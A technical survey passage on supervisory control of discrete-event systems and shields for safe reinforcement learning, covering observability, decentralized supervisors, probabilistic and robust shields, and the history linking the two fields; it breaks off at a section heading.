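*On observability of discrete-event systems*, by Lin and Wonham, and *Supervisory control of discrete-event processes with partial observations*, by Cieslak, Desclaux and colleagues, both from 1988, established when a supervisor with partial observation exists. Ramadge and Wonham state the result for a nonempty specification $K$ that contains all its prefixes. A supervisor that sees only $P(\sigma)$ can enforce exactly $K$ if and only if $K$ is controllable and observable. The supervisor allows a controllable event $e$ after an observation if $K$ permits $e$ after at least one permitted history that fits the observation.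 The actual history may be different, but observability ensures that $K$ permits $e$ there too.

### Two good supervisors and no best one

Suppose a worker can enter the area around a press (event $u$) and the press can start (event $b$), each at most once. Starting the press bolts the door, so $u$ cannot follow $b$. The supervisor can lock the door and switch off the press, so both events are controllable. The door has no sensor, so $u$ is hidden. The plant's histories are $\varepsilon$, $u$, $b$ and $ub$, and the specification excludes only $ub$.

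The histories $\varepsilon$ and $u$ look the same to the supervisor, but the specification permits $b$ only after $\varepsilon$, so the specification is not observable. The supervisor can lock the door and let the press run, which enforces $\{\varepsilon,b\}$, or leave the door open and keep the press off, which enforces $\{\varepsilon,u\}$. Both of these smaller specifications are observable, but their union, the original specification, is not. Neither supervisor is more permissive than the other, and no supervisor that stays within the specification permits everything that either of them permits.

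With full observation, a designer could merge the two by preventing the press from starting once the worker has entered. Here, the merged supervisor would have to respond to an event it can't observe.

A designer who wants a unique best answer can demand more than observability. A specification that contains all its prefixes is normal if the observation alone settles whether a history is permitted:

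$$K=\mathcal{L}(G)\cap P^{-1}(P(K)).$$

Here $P^{-1}(P(K))$ is the set of all strings that look the same to the supervisor as some string in $K$. Unions of normal specifications are normal, so every specification has a largest part that is both normal and controllable. But a supervisor that enforces this part can never forbid a hidden event. For the press, the largest normal part is $\{\varepsilon,u\}$, so the door stays open and the press never runs.

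Ramadge and Wonham give the example of a one-way track with four sections, on which two vehicles must never be in the same section. A traffic light can stop a vehicle between sections 1 and 2, but no detector there registers when one passes. Nothing can stop a vehicle between sections 2 and 3. The normal solution leaves the light unused and keeps the second vehicle at the station until the first has entered section 4. A supervisor that used the light could let the second vehicle into section 1 once the first had reached section 3, and hold the second vehicle there.

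Cai, Zhang and Wonham (2013), in *Relative Observability of Discrete-Event Systems and its Supremal Sublanguages*, propose a condition between observability and normality. It tests each part of a specification against lookalikes from one fixed, larger set of histories, including those the part excludes. The condition is also preserved under unions and lets the supervisor forbid hidden events. In a guideway example of this kind, it permits more behaviour than normality does. But it doesn't help with the press. If the fixed set is the original specification, $\{\varepsilon,b\}$ fails because $u$ still counts as a lookalike of $\varepsilon$, and the unique answer is again to keep the press off.

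### Shields that track where the agent might be

The press has no best supervisor because the supervisor can forbid an event that it can't observe. A learning agent can observe its own actions, so a shield doesn't usually have this problem.

If the supervisor sees every controllable event, any controllable and observable specification that contains all its prefixes is also normal. This is because no event can take a lookalike of a permitted history out of the specification. An uncontrollable event can't, because the specification is controllable. A controllable event is visible, so it also occurs in the permitted history after the same observations, and by observability it is then permitted in the lookalike too. A largest enforceable part therefore exists again, and so does a most permissive shield for safety.

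Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, use shields that track the belief support, the set of all states that fit the observations and actions so far. After action $a$ and observation $z$, the set $B$ becomes

$$B'=\{s' : z \text{ is possible in } s' \text{ and } \mathcal{P}(s,a,s')>0 \text{ for some } s\in B\}.$$

The shield allows an action only if every belief support that might follow is winning. Checking this requires a list of the possible transitions, but not their probabilities.

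A belief support can be losing even if the agent could stay safe from each state in it. Suppose a drone in cell A can avoid a crash only by flying north, and a drone in cell B only by flying south. A drone that might be in either cell has no safe action. The shield therefore has to keep the drone from getting into a position where it can't tell the two cells apart. Carr and colleagues also gave agents without a shield the belief support as extra input. This helped the agents learn, but they still took unsafe actions.

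A model with $N$ states has $2^N-1$ possible belief supports, which is more than a million for 20 states. Carr and colleagues' shields must also keep a goal reachable. Deciding whether a policy can avoid all unsafe states and reach the goal with probability one is EXPTIME-complete, so no polynomial-time algorithm can do it in general. For supervisors, Ramadge and Wonham report a polynomial-time test for whether a specification is exactly enforceable, but Rudie and Willems (1993) note that no polynomial-time algorithm produces the supervisor.

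*Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* reduces the amount of computation by splitting the model into parts and building a shield for each. The agent may take an action only if every shield allows it. The table gives some of the paper's computing times.

| Task | States in the whole model | Time | States in one part | Time for all parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
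| Maze with traps, size 16 | 257 | 6,314 s | 101 | 1,504 s |
| Maze with traps, size 20 | 401 | timed out | 145 | 1,605 s |
| Escape from a faster robot, size 8 | 10,368 | 1,510 s | 2,501 | 213 s |
| Interception of a robot, size 10 | 9,690 | 1,861 s | 4,705 | 450 s |
| Interception of a robot, size 16 | 49,235 | timed out | 10,032 | 4,601 s |

The maze is hard despite its few states because the agent observes only whether it is at a trap, at the exit or somewhere else, so many cells look alike. In the other two tasks, the agent sees part of its surroundings. The paper reports an overall gain of two orders of magnitude, but these times show a smaller one. The larger interception task, which only the split method solved, has about five times as many states as the smaller one.

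The paper proves that the combined shield never allows an action that leads to a forbidden state, but the individual shields may still have no action in common. If cells A and B belong to different parts, one shield allows only "north" and the other only "south", so the drone has no allowed action.

### Several supervisors

Large plants often have several supervisors, each of which sees some of the events and can forbid some of them. Usually, an event can occur only if every supervisor that can forbid it allows it. Karen Rudie and Wonham found in 1992 which specifications such a group can enforce exactly. As Tripakis and Rudie explain in *Decentralized Observation of Discrete-Event Systems*, Rudie and Wonham's condition, co-observability, requires that whenever a controllable event would break the specification, at least one supervisor that can forbid the event can tell from its own observations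 that it should forbid the event.

Formally, let $P_i$ delete the events that supervisor $i$ can't see. Suppose $\sigma\in\overline{K}$, and the plant can produce a controllable event $e$ with $\sigma e\notin\overline{K}$. Then some supervisor $i$ that can forbid $e$ must satisfy

$$\sigma' e\notin\overline{K}\quad\text{for every } \sigma'\text{ with } P_i(\sigma')=P_i(\sigma).$$

For a specification that satisfies the closure condition, suitable supervisors exist if and only if it is controllable and co-observable.

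Suppose machines 1 and 2 start at unpredictable times and then keep running. Machine 3 needs extra current when it starts, so it must not start while both of the others are running. Supervisor 1 sees only machine 1 start, supervisor 2 sees only machine 2 start, and either can keep machine 3 off. Once both machines are running, neither supervisor can tell whether the machine it doesn't see is still idle. The two therefore can't enforce the rule without also blocking some permitted starts, although a single supervisor that saw both machines could.

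The supervisors can enforce a stricter rule. Supervisor 1 can keep machine 3 off whenever machine 1 is running, or supervisor 2 can keep it off whenever machine 2 is running. Neither rule is more permissive than the other, and their union permits exactly what the original rule permits. So co-observability isn't preserved under unions either.

In *Relative Coobservability in Decentralized Supervisory Control of Discrete-Event Systems*, Cai, Zhang and Wonham (2016) extend their earlier repair to several supervisors. Their stronger condition has a largest solution and an algorithm to compute it, but it requires all supervisors that can forbid an event to reach the same decision independently. They call this a shortcoming, and it is a severe one in the example because machine 3 could never start. If machine 3 could start when machines 1 and 2 are idle, supervisor 1 would also have to allow it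 when only machine 2 is running, since supervisor 1 can't tell the two situations apart. For the same reason, supervisor 2 would then have to allow it when both are running.

### What no algorithm can decide

An algorithm can always check whether a given specification is co-observable. Tripakis and Rudie note that this takes polynomial time if the number of supervisors is fixed. *Deciding Co-observability is PSPACE-Complete* (2003) shows that the problem is PSPACE-complete if the number may vary, so a polynomial-time algorithm for that case is very unlikely.

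If a specification fails the check, supervisors may still be able to enforce part of it. When safety is the only requirement, it is again enough to test supervisors that always forbid everything they can, since these need no observations. But if the supervised plant must also be nonblocking, the problem is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can tell for every plant and specification whether suitable local supervisors exist. *Computation of Controllable and Coobservable Sublanguages in Decentralized Supervisory Control via Communication* (2015) distinguishes these two cases, and *Undecidability in decentralized supervision* (Thistle, 2005) focuses on the undecidable one.

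Tripakis (2001), in *Undecidable problems of decentralized observation and control*, first considers a problem without control. Several observers each record the events they can see, then pool their complete records afterwards. The problem is to decide whether the pooled records are always enough to tell if the plant's behaviour was good or bad. Tripakis calls this joint observability and proves that it is decidable for one observer and undecidable for two or more. He uses this result to show that a related control problem is also undecidable.

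In an example from Tripakis and Rudie, a plant repeats the sequence $ab$ any number of times and may then produce extra $b$s, which are bad. One observer sees only the $a$s and the other only the $b$s. Comparing the two counts reveals any extra $b$s, but the counts can be arbitrarily large, so no finite memory can hold them.

Tripakis and Rudie propose a stricter condition, under which at least one observer must always be able to tell good behaviour from bad without the others' records. The plant with the extra $b$s fails it. The condition is decidable, and with $n$ observers, $p$ states for the plant and $m$ for the good behaviour, checking it takes time of order $p^{n+2}m^{n+1}$. The observers can be finite automata.

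### Shields for several agents

A single shield for a whole team can use the joint state to compute a list of safe joint actions, but the agents then have to coordinate their choices at every step. If they can't communicate, each agent needs its own list, and every combination of one action from each list must be safe.

Suppose two robots reach a narrow crossing, and the only unsafe joint action is for both to go. Separate lists can't offer "go" to both robots, so either robot 1 chooses freely and robot 2 must wait, or the other way round. There are again two best solutions, even though both robots see the full state, because neither sees what the other is choosing at that moment. Supervisors that see every event don't have this difficulty, since events occur one at a time. Once the first robot has gone, the second robot's supervisor can forbid it to follow.

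If all agents see the full state, separate lists of allowed actions for each agent exist whenever a central shield does, because a designer can pick one safe joint action for each state and give each agent its part. Leaving the agents more freedom than that is difficult. The problem is much harder when the agents see different things, and *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* notes that most verification problems are undecidable in a distributed setting.

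The review cites work on both centralized and decentralized shields for teams of agents, including *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Elsayed-Aly and colleagues, 2021). According to *Compositional shield synthesis*, Melcer and colleagues designed decentralized shields that need no communication between agents. Brorholt and colleagues later used assume-guarantee reasoning to build a separate shield for each agent. Each shield may rely on the other agents to keep their guarantees.

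### How components multiply the states

A plant made of ten independent components with five states each has $5^{10}=9{,}765{,}625$ combined states, before the designer adds a specification. The basic algorithm's running time grows with the square of this number, so its bound is about $10^{14}$ steps. An eleventh such component would multiply the bound by 25.

Modular supervision avoids building the combined model by giving each requirement its own small supervisor. Ramadge and Wonham describe a factory in which two machines fill a buffer with three slots and a third machine empties it. All three can break down, and there are rules about the order of repairs. A single supervisor for all the requirements has 96 states and 302 transitions. In the modular solution, the supervisor that prevents overflow subtracts the number of filling machines at work from the number of empty slots, and lets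 neither machine start when the result is zero. Together, the small supervisors permit exactly what the single one does.

Combining supervisors doesn't always work. Suppose a robot can leave a room by the left or the right door, and one supervisor closes the left door while another closes the right. Each is nonblocking by itself, but together they trap the robot. To rule out such conflicts, a designer may have to search the combined model after all.

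Some coordination problems stay easy however many components there are. One is to ensure that at most $k$ components are in a critical state at once, without changing what any component can do by itself. Ramadge and Wonham report that this problem can be solved in polynomial time if the components share no events, but that no polynomial-time algorithm can solve it if they share just one.

Hidden events make modular design even harder. When some events are hidden, hierarchical and modular methods rely on two conditions called observation consistency and modified observation consistency. Miao, Komenda and colleagues prove in *Supervisory Control under Partial Observation* that no algorithm can check either condition, even for systems with only five events.

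### Looking only a few steps ahead

Another way to avoid building the full model is to compute each decision while the system runs. Chung, Lafortune and Lin introduced this approach to supervisory control in *Limited Lookahead Policies in Supervisory Control of Discrete Event Systems* (1992). After every event, the supervisor builds a tree of everything the plant could do in the next $N$ events, solves the supervisor problem for that tree, and applies the result only to the next event.

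The supervisor also needs a rule for histories that are unfinished at the edge of the tree. An optimistic supervisor treats them as safe and a conservative one treats them as violations. In the version of the small factory where machine 1 works in ten uncontrollable stages, both rules fail with a window of five events. The optimistic supervisor starts machine 1 when the buffer is full, because the overflow lies beyond the window. The conservative supervisor never starts machine 1, even when the buffer is empty, because the machine would still be working at the edge of the window.

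A longer window solves the problem. For a pure safety specification, the supervisor only has to check what uncontrollable events could do after the next event. In this factory, at most eleven such events can occur in a row, ten from machine 1 and one from machine 2. With a window of 13 events, the conservative supervisor therefore makes the same decisions as the most permissive one. If a plant can produce uncontrollable events forever, no window is long enough for this argument.

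Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2020) developed a similar method for shields in *Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems*. A robot that enters a corridor has no decision to make until it reaches the other end, so the shield does its computation in the meantime. The shield works out every situation the robot might find there, given all the ways the other agents could move. For each available action, it then calculates the lowest achievable probability of a violation within the next $k$ steps. It blocks an action if this risk is too high compared with that of the safest action.

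The shield always leaves the robot at least one action, but that action may be dangerous. Like the optimistic supervisor, the shield ignores what happens beyond its horizon, so the robot can reach a state where every action carries a high risk. Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022), in *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, acknowledge this and recommend a horizon longer than the distance between any two neighbouring decision points. They also can't guarantee that the computation finishes in time, so the robot must be able to wait.

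They tested the method on a two-player version of the video game *Snake*. Agents with a shield did better during training in every experiment. But in most experiments, agents trained with a shield were less safe once it was removed than agents trained without one, even if they had been penalized for blocked actions. In their partially observable tasks, Carr and colleagues phased the shield out gradually, and their agents stayed safe without it.

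## What remains guaranteed when the model is probabilistic or wrong?

A worst-case shield must guard against every event its model allows, however unlikely, so for some systems it can permit almost nothing. Suppose a drone's motor has a one-in-a-million chance of failing at each step, and a failure in the air means a crash. An opponent who controls the motor can stop it right after take-off, so the winning region contains only states on the ground. An engineer could leave motor failures out of the model, but then the shield's guarantee would not cover them. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes a compromise in which the model includes the probability of each failure and the shield keeps the probability of harm low.

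### Limiting the risk

Let $x_h(s)$ be the lowest probability of reaching an unsafe state within $h$ steps that any policy can achieve from state $s$. It is 1 if $s$ is unsafe. For every other state, $x_0(s)=0$ and

$$x_h(s)=\min_{a}\sum_{s'}\mathcal{P}(s,a,s')\,x_{h-1}(s').$$

A probabilistic shield allows action $a$ in state $s$ if the sum for that action is at most a threshold $\varepsilon$. The computation takes time linear in the number of states, the number of actions and the horizon $h$.

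The motor has about a 0.1% chance of failing within 1,000 steps, so a shield with a threshold of 1% lets the drone fly. Over an unlimited number of steps, a motor in constant use fails with probability one, so the horizon has to be finite. Designers can set the horizon to the length of the mission, the expected battery life or the time a safety procedure takes.

The threshold applies to each decision separately. An action within the threshold can still, with bad luck, put the drone in a state where every action exceeds it. The shield then needs a fallback, such as landing or allowing only the safest action.

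### A risk that is acceptable once

The review uses a thought experiment to illustrate a deeper difficulty. At each step, an agent can take a safe action A or a risky action B, and the probability of harm within four steps must not exceed 10%. If each B causes harm with probability 8%, for example, taking B once is acceptable, but taking it twice raises the probability of harm to $1-0.92^2=15.36\%$. The review considers three rules for B, which have the following effects at 8% per use.

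| The shield allows B | Highest risk over four steps | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| whenever the agent could still stay within the limit afterwards | 28.4% | the agent can break the limit |
| only if the agent has not taken it before | 8% | risks count against the agent even after it has survived them |
| never | 0% | the shield blocks acceptable behaviour |

The review adopts the threshold rule given above, shown in the top row. After a B that did no harm, the risks ahead are the same as before, so the shield allows another B. The review acknowledges that an agent can break the specification this way, but it describes rules that remember past risks as conservative and hard to compute. Limiting the risk of the whole mission nevertheless requires such a memory. Without it, an operator who accepts a 10% risk for the mission can face a 28% risk.

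### Two safe policies that make an unsafe one

Counting solves this puzzle for an agent that doesn't choose at random, because the shield only has to allow one B. Counting fails when chance can send the agent down different paths. Suppose a gust carries a drone to the left or right of a building, with a 50% probability of each. On either side, the drone can take a shortcut with a 20% risk of a crash or a detour with no risk. The limit is again 10%.

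A policy that takes the shortcut only on the left has a total risk of $0.5\times20\%=10\%$, and so does one that takes it only on the right. A supervisor that merged the two policies would allow both shortcuts, for a total risk of 20%. Every history under the merged policy is also a history under one of the originals. In ordinary safety problems, each history is safe or unsafe by itself, so the merged policy is safe if both originals are. A limit on probability applies to all the histories together, so the merged policy can exceed the limit even when both originals meet it. Closure under union therefore fails, and a single most permissive answer is no longer guaranteed.

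*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) proves that no shield design can avoid this. Suppose a shield always keeps the risk within the limit and never interferes with a policy that does so by itself. If the drone tries to take the shortcut on the left, the shield must allow it, because the drone may be following the policy that takes the shortcut only there. It must allow the shortcut on the right for the same reason. The shield therefore never stops a drone that takes the shortcut on both sides, and that drone breaks the limit. The paper constructs a five-state example like this for every threshold strictly between 0 and 1. At a threshold of 0, the ordinary worst-case shield meets both requirements.

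The press with the unmonitored door also had two best supervisors, because the supervisor couldn't detect whether the worker had entered. Here the shield can observe every event, but it has no information about what the drone would have done on the other side of the building.

Heck and colleagues therefore propose shields that weaken one of the two requirements. An optimistic shield assumes that the drone would have acted as safely as possible on the other side. It adds up the extra risk the drone has taken, weighted by the probability of getting into each situation. Each shortcut contributes $0.5\times20\%=10\%$, which is just within the limit, so the shield allows both. A pessimistic shield assumes that the drone would have taken the greatest possible risk on the other side. That risk alone uses up the 10%, so the shield forbids both shortcuts.

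"Saturated" shields lie between these extremes. They are safe, but allowing any further policy would make them unsafe. One allows only the left shortcut and another only the right. There are infinitely many more, because a shield can let the drone take the left shortcut with probability up to $p$ and the right one with probability up to $1-p$. None of these shields is more permissive than another.

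To build such a shield, Heck and colleagues start with the worst-case shield and go through a log of the agent's past choices. They allow each choice if doing so keeps the highest possible risk within the limit. The order matters because allowing one choice can use up the risk that a later one would need. The shield can also add choices during operation, but only between runs. If it updated at every step, it would allow the left shortcut whenever the gust blew left and the right one whenever it blew right, and the total risk would again be 20%.

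In one experiment, a drone trained without regard for safety crashed with probability 24%, above the 20% limit. The experiment also included an earlier type of shield, which blocks actions that raise the lowest achievable risk by more than a fixed amount.

| Shield | Probability of a crash | Share of choices allowed |
|---|---|---|
| worst-case | 0% | 20.7% |
| limit on the added risk of each action | 24.0% | 100% |
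| built from a log | 20.0% | 65.6% |
| built during operation | 16.0% | 53.8% |
| built from a log, ignoring the history | 5.4% | 23.9% |

The older type of shield had no effect here, although it sometimes does well. With a drone that acted at random, it kept the risk at 5.2% and allowed 83.9% of choices, while the shield built from a log allowed 72.2%. But nothing guarantees such a result in advance.

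### Ranking the candidates

An engineer who has to choose among incomparable shields can score them. In *Permissive Controller Synthesis for Probabilistic Systems*, Dräger, Forejt and colleagues (2015) attach a penalty to forbidding each action, then look for the rule with the lowest total penalty that ensures every policy following it satisfies the specification. If forbidding the left shortcut has a penalty of 2 and forbidding the right one has a penalty of 1, the best rule forbids only the right one.

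Finding the best rule is NP-hard, even though the rules depend only on the current state. The classical algorithm for supervisors, by contrast, takes polynomial time. The proof of hardness encodes the knapsack problem, which asks for the most valuable set of items within a weight limit. Dräger and colleagues use optimization software that finds better and better valid rules, so an engineer can stop it early and still have a safe rule.

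They also consider rules that forbid actions at random, which can achieve lower penalties but may have no optimum. Their example is like the drone that can circle or land and must eventually land. If forbidding another circle costs 1, a rule that forbids it with probability $q$ at each step has a penalty of $q$. The drone lands with probability one for any $q>0$, so a smaller positive $q$ is always better, but at $q=0$ the drone may circle forever.

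### Supervisors with probabilities

Supervisory control theory included probabilistic models much earlier. In *Supervisory Control of Probabilistic DES*, Lawford and Wonham (1993) study plants in which each event has a probability. Their supervisor enables each controllable event with a chosen probability. When it disables an event, the remaining events share that event's probability in proportion to their own, as under an action mask. The specification gives a probability for every event sequence, and the supervised plant must match these probabilities exactly.

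*A Framework for Supervisory Control of Probabilistic Discrete Event Systems* (Pantelic, Lawford and Postma) describes a robot whose two sensors share a processor. When both are waiting, sensor 1 gets the processor with probability 95% and sensor 2, which warns of obstacles, with probability 5%. The specification requires these probabilities to be 20% and 80%. The supervisor can meet this by always enabling access for sensor 2 and enabling it for sensor 1 with probability $x$. Sensor 1 then gets the processor with probability $0.95x$, which must equal 0.2, so $x\approx0.21$.

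For a probabilistic plant, controllability concerns probabilities as well as events. A supervisor can't disable uncontrollable events, so the ratios between their probabilities stay the same. If a motor failure is twice as likely as a sensor failure in some state of the plant, no supervisor can make the two equally likely in that state. When no supervisor can match the specification exactly, Pantelic and colleagues first compute the largest part of the allowed sequences that is controllable and never gets stuck, then bring its probabilities as close as possible to the specified ones.

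Lawford and Wonham's supervisor determines how often every sequence of events occurs, whereas a probabilistic shield only limits the risk of harm and leaves everything else to the agent. The models also differ in what is random. In Lawford and Wonham's plant, controllable events occur at random, while in a Markov decision process the agent chooses the action and only the result is random.

Kumar and Garg (2001) come closer to shielding. Their supervisor must prevent illegal sequences entirely and keep the probabilities of legal ones above given minimums.

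### When the model leaves something out

All these guarantees concern the model. For safety, they carry over to a real system $G'$ if the model $G$ can produce everything that the real system can, that is, if $\mathcal{L}(G')\subseteq\mathcal{L}(G)$. Then, for any supervisor $S$,

$$\mathcal{L}(S/G')=\mathcal{L}(S/G)\cap\mathcal{L}(G').$$

*Robust Nonblocking Supervisory Control of Discrete-Event Systems* (Bourdon, Lawford and Wonham, 2005) states this equation for completed tasks, and the same reasoning covers all histories. After a given history, the supervisor makes the same decision in the real system as in the model. Anything that can happen in the supervised real system can therefore also happen in the supervised model, where it is safe.

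Nonblocking does not carry over in this way, because the model may contain a path to a marked state that the real system lacks, such as one to a landing site that no longer exists.

The safety guarantee can fail if the model leaves out something the environment can do. In the hot-water tank, suppose the engineer assumes that the household never draws more than half a litre per second. The shield can then let the agent close the valve at 2.5 litres, after which the valve has to stay closed for three seconds. If somebody opens a second tap and the outflow rises to 1 litre per second, the level drops to 0.5 litres after two seconds, below the safe minimum of 1 litre. This happens even though the shield allowed every action and its calculation was correct for the model.

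If an engineer implements the shield's game literally, the error also disables the shield from then on. The first drop in the water level that the model rules out moves the game to the paradise state, where every action is acceptable, so the shield would let the agent keep the valve closed until the tank was empty. An alarm or a switch to a fallback would be a better response to such an observation.

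A worst-case shield requires only a model of which transitions are possible, while a probabilistic shield also requires their probabilities. If the model puts the risk of action B at 8% but the real risk is 12%, taking B even once exceeds the 10% limit, although the model contains every possible transition.

### One supervisor for several possible plants

An engineer who isn't sure which model is right can design for all the candidates. *Robust and adaptive supervisory control of discrete event systems* (Lin, 1993) establishes when a single supervisor can enforce the same behaviour on every plant in a given set. Bourdon and colleagues extend the approach to plants that have different specifications and must also be nonblocking.

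They combine the candidates $G_1,\dots,G_n$ into one plant $G$ that can do whatever any of them can. A supervisor that achieves $K$ on this combined plant and is nonblocking for every candidate exists if and only if the nonempty specification $K\subseteq\mathcal{L}_m(G)$ is controllable, satisfies the closure condition and has the property

$$\overline{K\cap\mathcal{L}_m(G_i)}=\overline{K}\cap\overline{\mathcal{L}_m(G_i)}\quad\text{for every } i.$$

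The last condition means that, whichever plant is the real one, every permitted history in it can still lead to a permitted completed task in that plant. Combining behaviours that meet all three conditions gives a behaviour that also meets them, so when the problem has a solution, all maximally permissive solutions permit the same behaviour. Unlike a limit on probability, uncertainty about the plant still leaves a single most permissive behaviour.

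Designing a supervisor to work under several possible models makes it stricter. Suppose nobody knows whether machine 1 in the small factory holds its finished part while the buffer is full or drops it anyway. A supervisor that works in both cases must stop machine 1 from starting when the buffer is full, which is unnecessary if the machine holds its part.

Lin also proposed adaptive supervision, which rules out candidate plants that could not have produced the observed events. The supervisor may then be able to relax its restrictions. This never helps in the factory, because the machine that drops its parts can produce every history that the other machine can, so no observation rules it out.

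### Estimating the risks from samples

In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) address a similar problem with probabilities. They try each action many times in a simulator and compute an interval for the probability of each result. The shield must keep the risk within the limit even for the worst combination of probabilities in these intervals.

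Samples alone can never prove that a transition is impossible, just as observation could not rule out the machine that drops its parts. If an action causes no crash in 100 trials, their formula gives a 95% confidence interval of 0 to 3.6% for its crash probability. After 1,000 trials without a crash, the upper end is still about 0.4%. To exclude a transition, an engineer has to know which transitions exist or assume a minimum probability for each.

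Their shield keeps a risk budget $y$, which starts at the permitted probability of a violation. Along with each action $a$, the agent proposes a budget $v(s')$ for every possible next state $s'$. The shield accepts a deterministic choice if

$$\max_{\mu\in\mathcal{U}(s,a)}\sum_{s'}\mu(s')\,v(s')\le y,$$

where $\mathcal{U}(s,a)$ is the set of probability distributions that fit the intervals. For a random choice, the average of the left-hand side must be at most $y$. The budget for a state can't be lower than the computed bound on the risk that is unavoidable from there, so a crash always has a budget of 1.

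In the puzzle with action B, the budget starts at 10%. Taking B uses 8%. If the agent survives, its budget is then at most $(0.10-0.08)/0.92\approx2.2\%$, which is too little to take B again.

For the drone at the building, the two sides are equally likely, so their budgets must average at most 10%. The drone can assign 20% to the left and nothing to the right, or the reverse, but it must decide before the gust comes. This commitment gives the shield the information it lacks in the impossibility proof. If the probability that the gust blows left is known only to be between 40% and 60%, the left budget can be at most $0.10/0.6\approx16.7\%$, and the drone may take the left shortcut with probability at most 5/6.

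Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that every policy the shield allows is safe for all the probabilities in the intervals. If the risk bounds are exact and some technical assumptions hold, some allowed policy also achieves as much reward as any policy that is safe for all those probabilities. In the real environment, the safety guarantee holds with the confidence level of the intervals, which was 95% in their experiments.

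The experiments tested the shield on two versions each of a media-streaming task, a grid world and *Pacman*, with between 10 and 20,000 samples for each action in each state. The robust shields met the safety requirement, and their rewards approached those of a shield with the exact model as the number of samples grew. Shields that treated the estimated probabilities as exact often earned high rewards but frequently violated the safety requirement when samples were few. The safety rates are coarse because each configuration was run for only 15 episodes, but the proof does not depend on them.

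### Telling the failures apart

A shielded system can still cause harm if the specification or the model is wrong. If the algorithm finds no shield, it may be because none exists. The hot-water tank can illustrate all three cases.

| Case | In the hot-water tank | What the engineer observes | What has to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| wrong specification | the rules cover the water level but not its temperature, and the water scalds someone | harm, although the system kept every rule | the specification |
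| wrong model | the outflow is higher than the model allows | a broken rule, although the shield approved every action | the model |
| correct refusal | the tank holds only 7 litres | no shield, before anything has happened | the plant, the available actions or the specification |

The refusal to produce a shield for the small tank is correct. The tank's safe levels run from 1 to 6 litres, and the valve, once opened, must stay open for three seconds, which can add 6 litres. If the valve stays closed, the household can drain the tank. A larger tank or a valve that can close sooner would make a shield possible.

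A refusal can also be correct for the model but unnecessary for the real system. With few samples, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues could not construct a robust shield for a slippery version of *Pacman* because the intervals were too wide. With more samples, they could construct one under the same safety requirement.

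## Did shielding researchers know the older theory?

At least one shielding researcher knew the older theory. Rüdiger Ehlers, a co-author of the first paper on shields for learning agents, had already helped to formally connect supervisory control and reactive synthesis. Yet that paper never mentions supervisory control. Whether shields are a reinvention therefore depends on which ideas the founding authors took from which sources, and the best evidence is in their texts, reference lists and earlier work.

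### The founding papers

The 2017 preprint by Alshiekh and colleagues has 24 references, none of them to work on supervisory control. It also does not cite *Permissive strategies* (Bernet, Janin and Walukiewicz, 2002), a standard computer science source on strategies that leave as many moves open as possible.

"Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding" places its work between two fields that it calls "mostly isolated", safety in reinforcement learning and safety in formal methods. In the first field, the closest work it names has a human teacher advise a learning agent, and it compares the shield to a teacher who steps in only when absolutely necessary. In the second, it discusses controllers computed from a specification and a model. It credits the idea of a shield to the 2015 hardware paper by Bloem and colleagues and follows that paper's method for computing the winning region.

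Two of the works they discuss closely resemble shielding. In *Correct-by-synthesis reinforcement learning with temporal logic constraints*, Wen, Ehlers and Topcu (2015) first compute a permissive strategy, which satisfies the specification but leaves several actions open, and then use reinforcement learning to find which of those actions performs best. Junges and colleagues (2016) do something similar in a probabilistic model. Ehlers and Topcu also co-wrote the shielding paper, so they had combined a permissive strategy with a learning agent two years before it.

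Alshiekh and colleagues say their method adds two things to these works. The computation needed to build a shield depends on the specification and a very abstract model, not on parts of the system that are irrelevant to safety. Unlike the method of Wen and colleagues, their shield also works with function approximation, such as a neural network that estimates the value of each action. So they claim a new way to combine known techniques, but do not claim to have invented permissive control.

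Lack of space probably doesn't explain the missing citation in the 2018 conference paper by Alshiekh and colleagues, because their longer preprint doesn't mention supervisory control either. The conference version lists only 21 references, but the three dropped from the preprint have nothing to do with supervisory control. Two belonged to an experiment with the video game *Seaquest*, which Alshiekh and colleagues replaced with one based on *Pacman*. The third concerned a type of automaton that they needed only for pre-shields, which they also left out.

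### What Ehlers had already written

Ehlers, Lafortune and colleagues presented *Bridging the Gap between Supervisory Control and Reactive Synthesis* at a workshop on discrete-event systems in May 2014. The much longer journal version appeared online on 15 March 2016, about a year and a half before the shielding preprint. In its opening lines, they write that the two communities had worked "largely separately" and that they want to introduce both fields to non-experts.

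Ehlers is the first author of both versions, which reduce the supervisor's problem to a game and prove that a unique most permissive solution exists. This is the correspondence that matters for shields, and he very likely noticed it when he worked on them, since a shield is meant to forbid as few actions as possible. The bridge paper and the shielding preprint also acknowledge the same funding programme at the University of Bremen, where he worked.

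The two papers' reference lists nevertheless share only Amir Pnueli's 1977 paper on temporal logic and a work by Thomas Henzinger and Peter Kopke on computing controllers for systems with both continuous and discrete behaviour. Alshiekh and colleagues wrote for researchers in machine learning and formal methods, and chose their references for that audience.

The reference lists show that Ehlers knew of supervisory control, but not whether his five co-authors did. He may never have mentioned it to them, or they may have discussed it and left it out. But his knowledge rules out the simplest explanation, that a group of computer scientists reinvented supervisors without any of them having heard of the idea.

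Ehlers was not the only researcher to work on both sides.

| Researcher | Work on supervisory control | Work on shields or similar devices |
|---|---|---|
| Rüdiger Ehlers | the bridge to reactive synthesis (2014) | shields for learning agents (2017) |
| Stavros Tripakis | undecidability of decentralized control (2001), the bridge (2014) | decentralized shields, with Melcer and Amato (2022) |
| Anne-Kathrin Schmuck | comparison with reactive synthesis (2019) | strategy templates (2023), later used for liveness shields |
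| Giuseppe De Giacomo | supervisors for agent programs, with Lespérance and Muise (2012) | "restraining bolts" for learning agents (2019) |

Each of the four worked on supervisory control first. Tripakis is an especially clear case, because he studied problems with several supervisors and, two decades later, shields for several agents. De Giacomo's restraining bolts make a learning agent conform to a temporal logic specification, mainly by giving it additional rewards.

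### When the connection appeared in print

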